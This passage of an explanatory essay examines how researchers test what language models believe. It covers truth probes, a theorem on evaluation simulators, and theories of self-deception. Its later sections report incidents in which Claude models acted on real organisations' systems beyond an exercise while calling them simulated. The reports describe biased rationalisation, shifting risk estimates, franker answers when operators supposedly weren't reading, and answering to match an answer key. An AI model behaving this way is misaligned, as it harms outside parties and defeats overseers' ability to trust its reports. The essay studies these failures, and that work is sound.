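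The researchers then added reinforcement learning, with a reward for answers that followed the claim without mentioning the prompt. The model then did as well as separately trained models on some tests, but the added training also made those tests harder to trust, as Sutradhar and Roger warn. A model that writes "according to the facts provided" shows that it doesn't treat the claim as its own knowledge. If training penalizes that phrase, the success rate rises whether the model comes to treat the claim as knowledge or just stops writing the phrase.

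The researchers also ran a check that the training had not targeted. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it points towards, to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. The count was high when the original model processed a false claim in the tags. In the trained models, the count for false claims was about as low as for true ones, including after reinforcement learning. This makes it less likely that the models were internally rejecting the claims. But the lens came from the original model, and a low count of such words is only indirect evidence of belief.

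The same problem could affect any test of belief that becomes a training target. For example, if a company rewarded a model for matching its bets to its stated confidence, a good result on the betting test would then be only weak evidence that the bets and the stated confidence came from the same belief.

### Truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell trained a truth probe on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Burns and colleagues devised a method that needs no labels and looks for a reading that treats a statement and its negation as opposites. Of the four criteria, Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone, and Burns and colleagues relied on a form of coherence.

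Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both methods fail to generalise in basic ways. The sentences Azaria and Mitchell used contained no negations. Their probes were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

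A probe could fail like this if it detected only whether two things usually go together. Paris and France do, for example, but penguins and flying don't. The probe would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one, so it would score 50 per cent on an equal mixture of the two. It would look like an excellent truth detector to anyone who tested it only on plain statements.

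Adding negations removes one such confusion, but others are harder to remove. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also widely accepted and easy to look up. A probe that detects "most people accept this" would pass the same tests as one that detects "the model believes this", but it would mislead researchers when the model disagrees with most people.

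When Slocum and colleagues put claims in a model's prompt, the ordinary truth probe classed them as true, but the models often gave them up when challenged. The probe may have detected what was true according to the conversation rather than what the model would defend on reflection.

Probes also need testing on models that say one thing and believe another, and such models are hard to find. *Did you lie?* concludes that most existing models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. The paper introduces 13 new ones whose chain of thought contains evidence of the opposite belief. Detectors based on internal activity or token probabilities worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. All of them did much worse when the lying came from training.

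### When a probe and an answer disagree

Researchers have sometimes found that a probe classifies statements more accurately than the model's answers do. Some concluded that the model knows the truth and lies about it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) divides disagreements between probes and answers into confabulation, deception and heterogeneity.

Suppose a model gives a false statement a 95 per cent probability of being true. If a probe of the model's internal state gives the statement 50 per cent, the model's answer expresses confidence that the internal signal doesn't support. This is called confabulation. If the probe gives it 5 per cent, the internal signal strongly contradicts the answer. This is called deception, and it is the only kind of disagreement that resembles a lie. In a third kind, heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the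 model's answers are more accurate on others, so combining the two can be more accurate than using either alone.

Most disagreements between the probe and the model's answer arose where one of them was uncertain. In many cases the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they were confidently right more often. This makes lying a poor general explanation for the models studied. A mismatch between the probe and the answer also need not be deception. The probe may be wrong about what the model represents, or the model may represent the truth and fail to use it when it writes the answer.

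Truth probes can also miss deception, because a model can mislead people without saying anything false. If every sentence is true and the model represents it as true, a probe that looks for falsehoods won't detect the deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them could reliably mislead in this way.

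### What the impossibility result proves

Developers could try to train a model to report its beliefs instead of reading those beliefs directly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. This limit matters most when people can't check the model's answers themselves.

The proof requires a distinction between truth and honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the speaker thinks most likely. For a question about $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest if

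$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible } y'$$

where $o$ is what the system observes and $P_A$ are the probabilities according to its own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will occasionally make a false call that is perfectly honest. Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems a sensible way to train for honesty.

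Suppose engineers train a system to report whether pieces of code are correct, and every training label is right. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct, or it might learn to report what the engineers would say about it. The researchers call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator. Both kinds give the same answers and earn the same reward throughout training. Their answers differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineers to spot. The simulator labels that code correct, even if its own model of the world includes the bug.

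According to the main theorem, a training method with no preference among fully capable systems may produce the simulator instead of the honest system. This can happen even if the evaluations in training are perfect, as long as the evaluators would make mistakes elsewhere. If they make predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable system will be a simulator, because the simulator scores higher than the honest system. For example, with 1,000 pieces of code and ten predictable mistakes, the simulator scores 1,000 points and the honest system scores 990.

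Friedl and colleagues prove that dishonesty is possible when the evaluations are perfect, but not that it is likely. Real training methods tend to favour some solutions over others that earn the same reward, and nobody has shown whether they favour honesty. The proof also makes the strong assumption that the system is "fully capable", meaning that it chooses the best policy under every possible change to the environment. It assumes too that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. Without shared variables, the problem would probably be harder, because the system might have no belief that corresponds to the question.

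An evaluation simulator that calls faulty code correct with near-certainty may have no false belief about the code. It may have correctly predicted what the engineers would say. Nobody could tell this apart from an honest mistake by looking only at the answer and its confidence.

The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that use a system's internal states. But when a probe is trained on statements that people have checked, it is similarly unclear whether the probe detects what is true or what people would judge to be true. To find out, researchers could test it on statements that most people would get wrong but a computer can check, such as the claim that a piece of code that looks correct fails on a rare input.

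## Telling self-deception from honest error and from lying

A test that shows a model believes something false doesn't show how the model came to believe it. Suppose three academics each tell a colleague that a journal was wrong to reject their article, though every rejection was fair. The journal sent Ana another author's report by mistake, and she reasonably concluded that the referees hadn't understood her paper. Ben knows the criticisms are right but wants to save face. Don hopes the rejection was unfair, and as he reads the comments he decides that the referees missed a complex point. When he rereads everything a few weeks later in a calmer mood, he sees that the referees were right.

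Ana made an honest error, Ben lied and Don deceived himself. Ana and Don both believe what they say, but Ana followed her evidence, while Don's hope affected how he read his. Ben is trying to mislead people by saying something he believes is false. All three say the same thing, so to tell them apart, an observer has to find out what each one believes and how each one handled the evidence. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) uses Don's case to argue that self-deception is less mysterious than it sounds.

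The distinction became a practical matter in 2026, when Claude models acted on real organisations' computer systems while writing that those systems were simulated.

### Two paradoxes

Many philosophers have modelled self-deception on lying to someone else. A liar believes one thing and sets out to make the victim believe the opposite. If Don did this to himself, he would have to believe as the deceiver that the rejection was fair, and as the victim that it was unfair. Philosophers call this the static paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) notes that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs without putting them together, so only holding both in full awareness seems impossible.

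The dynamic paradox is that Don could deceive himself on purpose only if he knew what he was doing, and a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

Intentionalists, who think that self-deceivers mean to deceive themselves, answer by dividing the mind, and some divide it over time. In one example, an official destroys the records of her illegal dealings and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget what she did. A year later she has forgotten, and the diary convinces her that she is innocent. She never believes that she is guilty and that she is innocent at the same time. But most self-deception is quicker. Don deceived himself in the time it took to read a letter.

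Others divide the mind into parts that exist at the same time. Donald Davidson proposed only a boundary that keeps conflicting attitudes apart, while Amélie Rorty proposed something closer to a second agent with its own beliefs and intentions. Critics find these divisions as puzzling as the paradoxes. Even many intentionalists would rather not assume a division that nothing else in psychology requires.

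### Motivated bias without a plan

Mele rejects the comparison between self-deception and lying. He once told his son that some keys were on a desk, mistakenly believing that they were. He deceived his son in the sense that he caused a false belief, but he did not intend to deceive him or know the truth. In his view, people can deceive themselves in the same way, provided that a motive rather than bad luck leads them to the false belief.

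An experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda shows how a motive can bias belief. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article that said caffeine gives women a disease associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the article described a milder danger, the women who were heavy consumers were as convinced as the others. They may have read the frightening version more critically or less carefully, but nothing suggests that they planned to mislead themselves.

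Mele describes several ways this happens. People misread evidence against what they hope for, as Don did, or even take it as evidence in favour. A student in love decides that a classmate who refuses to date him is playing hard to get. People also turn their attention away from unwelcome facts, or search harder for welcome ones. Some biases need no motive. People who test a hypothesis tend to look for cases that confirm it, whether or not they want it to be true. But a wish can set off such a bias by leading someone to test a particular hypothesis.

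Mele gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to, in a way that a motive has biased.
3. This treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way, not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence the person has at the time supports the opposite more strongly.

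He doesn't think the last condition is necessary, because some people avoid unwelcome evidence so well that the evidence they have supports their error. For readers who prefer degrees of belief, he counts a credence above 0.5 as believing.

Critics object that self-deceivers often act as though they know the truth. A student who insists that she is doing well in biology may refuse to look at her marks and hurry away from her teacher. Mele replies that merely suspecting the truth is enough to explain this behaviour. He later added two conditions to his account: the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance of being wrong, and wrongly regards the reasoning behind the belief as sound. The second condition answers Richard Holton, who pointed out that someone who openly admits to ignoring the evidence is wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived.

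### Anthropic's incidents and its retraction

Anthropic tests its models with exercises in which a model has to find information hidden in a fictional company's network. In several of these exercises, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The models then acted on the systems of real organisations outside the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the models' behavior in these incidents mainly to honest error. According to the post, the models mostly did what the exercise asked "while holding a false belief about whether the environment was real", and that belief was arguably reasonable.

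In September Anthropic withdrew that account, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". After further work, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. It also found recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

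The researchers read the models' chains of thought and interrupted copies of the runs with questions. They also reran the models from chosen points with edited evidence and examined their internal activity. They acknowledged that these methods have weaknesses. A chain of thought doesn't include everything that affects the model, and a model's answers change with the wording of a question. An edited rerun still contains the model's earlier harmful steps, which the model may continue. Tools that translate internal activity into text can produce false descriptions. Other language models graded most of the outputs, and the researchers could not check all the grades by hand. They trusted the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, although both depend on the model giving an accurate and honest account of its reasons.

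### Mythos 5 and the four conditions

The most serious of these incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions in one run and repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. This was false, but Mele's first condition also requires that the model believed it. The tests of belief described earlier depend on whether a belief affects what the model does, and the results here are mixed.

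Anthropic reran the model from a point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan. With added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns either way. The researchers then inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. After that, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its actions did depend on whether the internet was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

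For the second condition, biased treatment of evidence, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each result from the run without what had come before it. These instances judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system, so the model was evidently able to recognise the evidence. During the run itself, however, the model's reasoning clearly treated only 1 per cent that way. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

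This comparison alone doesn't prove bias, because the separate instances lacked the briefing. Someone with good reason to think that a network is sealed should be slow to conclude otherwise. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet. After ten independent signs, the odds are 1,000 to 1,024, or about even. After twenty, they are more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. The signs in an actual run aren't independent, since one elaborate simulation could produce many of them. An honest reasoner might therefore change its mind much more slowly, but it should still move towards believing that it is on the real internet.

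Mythos 5's answers changed in the opposite direction, and none of the changes followed the evidence. Around the time it committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later the figure was about 15 per cent, and it eventually fell almost to zero. It rose again to about 40 per cent after the program condensed the model's earlier text into a summary, though an earlier summary had lowered it.

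The model also changed its estimates when they became awkward. Asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite a 5 per cent chance of harming an outsider, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. A change from 5 to 1.5 per cent would require evidence about three and a half times more likely in a simulation than with a real target, and the question contained none. A person might lower an estimate after thinking harder, but thinking harder should also raise some estimates. In 56 per cent of cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of harm and faced this challenge, it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated. In 7 per cent, it stopped or limited its actions.

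Mele's third condition is that the biased treatment caused the belief. The separate instances had the same weights as the model in the run, so something in the text of the run must have changed how the model read the evidence. Part of the cause seems to have been the model's own earlier activity. It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder of what the task allowed was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own steps followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this momentum from earlier steps also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. Momentum isn't obviously a motive, though, because a system that treats its own output as evidence, as in the example of the prize and the frog, can become certain without favouring any conclusion.

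The fourth condition, that the evidence on balance pointed the other way, probably did not hold at the start. The briefing was false, and the model gave reasons for believing it, including that the systems showed a date in 2026. That is a poor argument, but a model that learned mostly from older text could make it honestly. The condition seems much more likely to have held hundreds of actions later, when the model had seen many signs of a real network. It still had not systematically tested whether the internet was real. If its evidence was still ambiguous, its failure to look for more resembles the selective evidence-gathering that Mele counts as self-deception even without the fourth condition.

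So Mythos 5 fits most of the definition, but it is unclear whether it believed its own claim and whether anything in it should be called a motive.

### The research model and Opus 4.7

A better example of something like belief comes from an internal research model with roughly the abilities of Mythos 5. Its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise. The model then reached the real internet and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Separate instances judged 66 per cent of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, compared with 31 per cent in the model's own reasoning. When the researchers replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

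Later the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. This was partly luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that point. But what it took to be true clearly affected whether it stopped. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated.

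Every time the researchers asked, the model also conceded, at least in part, that its reasoning had been biased. The question described the bias before asking about it, which weakens this evidence. In 28 per cent of its answers, however, the model went further and concluded that the internet was real after all.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. When questioned, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to act on the company's systems. It apparently assumed that anything it could reach under that name belonged to the exercise. In reruns, it questioned this assumption in only 1.5 per cent of cases, but when the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

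| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main false claim | The internet is simulated | The internet is a replica | The exercise permits this |
| Evidence judged real by separate instances | 79% | 66% | Not measured |
| Evidence judged real in the run | 1% | 31% | Not measured |
| Effect of signs that the target was real | Changed its statements, not its actions | Made it likelier to stop | None |

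The figures for Mythos 5 and the research model aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic measured the research model only while it was debating the question, and Mythos 5 hardly debated it.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, and signs of this made no difference to its behaviour. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which it acted on the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have acted on a false belief about permission. It was careless, but there is little sign that it twisted the evidence, since it hardly considered any. Ana would have been in a similar position if she had never checked whose report she was reading.

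### Four explanations of Mythos 5

Honest error explains how the run began, but not why the model became more confident as signs of a real network accumulated. A second incident also counts against honest error. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of the institute's 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it described a real software developer as a simulated persona.

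Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model's reasons for saying that a developer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred this from instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's files, but human programmers use such assistants too, so the instructions are no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers knew the right answer when they made the list, which may have made bad arguments for the wrong one easier to notice. Still, if these were ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the less convenient conclusion that the developer was real.

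Indifference explains Mythos 5's actions better than honest error does, because it would account for why signs that the situation was real changed what the model wrote but not what it did. In five places, the model responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work either way, though it wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them. On this reading, "it's simulated" was only something to write before carrying on. But complete indifference doesn't fit the reruns in which an unambiguous line made the model drop its original plan. The model may instead have needed a very high chance of harm before it would stop. Someone who honestly estimates a 5 per cent chance of harming a stranger and goes ahead is still reckless.

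Järviniemi and colleagues found an even larger gap between words and actions. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information that the developer or the internet was real. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued in every rerun. When the summary explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 reruns. Anthropic's single line probably worked better because it came immediately before the model's next step, much as the reminder did. In both sets of experiments, another model simulated the outside world, so a model that suspected a simulation was right, and that suspicion may have made it more willing to continue.

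The remaining explanation is that Mythos 5's reports were insincere. When the researchers presented a question as a private note that the model's operators would not read, it admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. This might mean that it hid its real view from operators. It also contradicted itself under questioning, and Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of its beliefs. That argument assumes that the model's beliefs stayed the same between answers. If each new question changed what it believed, every answer could have been sincere at the time.

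Anthropic also looked for doubts the model had not written down. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, a tool for translating internal activity rendered some of that activity as a sign that the environment was real. Activity linked to words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation and at 8.2 per cent in comparable text. The researchers consider these results weak, and they found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

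An older dispute about people suggests similar caution. The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim played recordings of voices to people. Some failed to recognise their own voice, but their skin still responded as it usually does when people recognise themselves. Gur and Sackheim concluded that these people held two contradictory beliefs, one of them unconscious. Mele objects that the body may react to a familiar voice more readily than the mind forms a belief about it. Similarly, a network may register signs of a real internet without believing that the internet is real.

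Lying therefore has the least support. Recklessness best explains why Mythos 5 acted as it did, and self-deception best describes how it reasoned, if the model had beliefs and motives at all.

### What could count as a motive

Don wants his article to be good. Nobody has shown that a language model wants anything in this sense, but motivated bias may not require feelings or conscious wishes. A motive could be whatever makes a system favour a conclusion because of what that conclusion lets it do, whether or not the evidence supports it. Mythos 5 would have such a motive if it favoured "simulated" because that answer let it finish the task, even if it did not care whether the internet was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think that finishing assigned tasks is the most likely motive, but say that this is difficult to analyse.

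In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if something had gone wrong with its environment. The model then always gave up within four steps of finding its target gone. The pressure to finish clearly affected what it did, but this doesn't show that removing the pressure would make it read the evidence better.

The other experiment changed the training. Anthropic took the version of Mythos 5 from halfway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more exercises in respecting limits. In such an exercise, the task may be impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the halfway version averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with extra exercises averaged 2.8. We would expect this if a drive to finish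 tasks causes the bias, but the extra exercises may also have taught the model to reason more carefully in general.

A model may assume it is in a simulation without having any motive to do so. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model may learn to assume one whenever it is unsure. This would be like the biases that Mele says can work without a wish. To separate the two explanations, researchers could set an exercise in which the model is allowed to act only on real systems, so that "simulated" becomes the inconvenient answer. A model following a habit should still answer "simulated", while one motivated to finish the task should answer "real".

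Mele's later work on the consequences of mistakes may explain why a bias appears in some situations and not others. A man who loves a certain chocolate will demand strong evidence before believing that exploited farmers produce it, because he would hate to give it up needlessly. If he works for a fair-trade organisation, he could lose his reputation by wrongly believing that the farmers are treated fairly, so he becomes more alert to signs of exploitation. A model that wrongly decides a network is real fails the exercise, but training never penalises the opposite mistake if its networks are always simulated. Training could therefore teach a model to demand much more evidence that a network is real than that it is simulated.

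A model may reason in a biased way to justify giving up on a task as well as to finish it. Anthropic's classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes. In Mythos 5's training, nearly a fifth of the flagged episodes involved an invented excuse to give up. Some flagged episodes were not self-deception. In one, the model worked out that the answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the answer key probably said 6. It didn't believe its answer, so this is closer to lying, or at least to telling an examiner what he wants to hear.

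### Hidden reasons in chains of thought

The incidents are few and complicated, but researchers can study biased reasoning on a larger scale with simple questions. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models thousands of multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint. The hint could be an expert's opinion, a tag that marked one option as correct, or an answer that the researchers attributed to the model and asked it to explain. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and aligned if the model would have chosen that option anyway.

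Models changed their answers most often when they had to explain an answer already attributed to them. This resembles the momentum in Mythos 5's run. They seldom switched to an option that the hint didn't favour, so random variation can't explain most of the changes. The main tests used only cases where the chain of thought never mentioned the hint.

They then trained probes to detect motivated reasoning from the models' internal activity. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could predict motivated reasoning about as well as the language model GPT-5 nano could after reading the whole chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. Probes could also identify which option the hint had favoured, with high accuracy at the beginning of the reasoning and near the end, but close to chance in the middle. The written argument may therefore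 have done little to determine the answer it seemed to support.

"Motivated" has a weaker meaning here than in Mele's definition. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that isn't sure of an answer may be right to follow it, but the model is wrong to then give other reasons. If Don changed his mind because a friend told him to, and then cited only the referees' comments, his account of his reasons would be misleading, but he might not be deceiving himself about the article. The experiment shows that a hidden influence can determine an answer, which is only one part of self-deception.

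Someone can also omit a reason without lying. Mele imagines a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but believes she simply wants to be a lawyer. She reports her reasons sincerely but gets them wrong. A model might likewise fail to mention a hint because it has no accurate representation of what influenced its answer.

### Sincere and still misleading

The biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars may give themselves away through shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice. Someone who no longer consciously knows the truth has less to hide, and so can mislead people without showing these signs. Trivers and William von Hippel later added that people who overrate themselves can show more confidence and gain socially as a result.

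There is little evidence for this theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics point out that people are poor at detecting lies, so there may have been little need for such a defence. Some data suggest that others trust strong self-deceivers less, not more. Not caring about the truth might also work as well as self-deception, without making people lose track of it. Neil Van Leeuwen thinks self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind, with no purpose of its own.

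Trivers assumed that self-deceivers still believe the truth unconsciously. Mele replies that this would spoil the advantage of self-deception, because an unconscious true belief could produce the same telltale signs as a conscious one, such as the skin responses in the voice experiment. Someone who no longer held the true belief, or had never formed it, would be a more convincing deceiver.

This point doesn't depend on evolution, so it applies to models too. A lie detector looks for a difference between what a speaker believes and says. If Mythos 5 kept some unspoken doubt, such a method might have found it in the 44 actions where the internal readings disagreed with the text. In the other 190 actions, the readings showed no such disagreement, and the claim that the internet was simulated was just as false. Asking a self-deceived speaker to be honest doesn't help either, because the speaker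 is already being honest. It is more useful to show the same evidence to someone with no task to finish, as Anthropic did when it gave separate instances of the model one result at a time.
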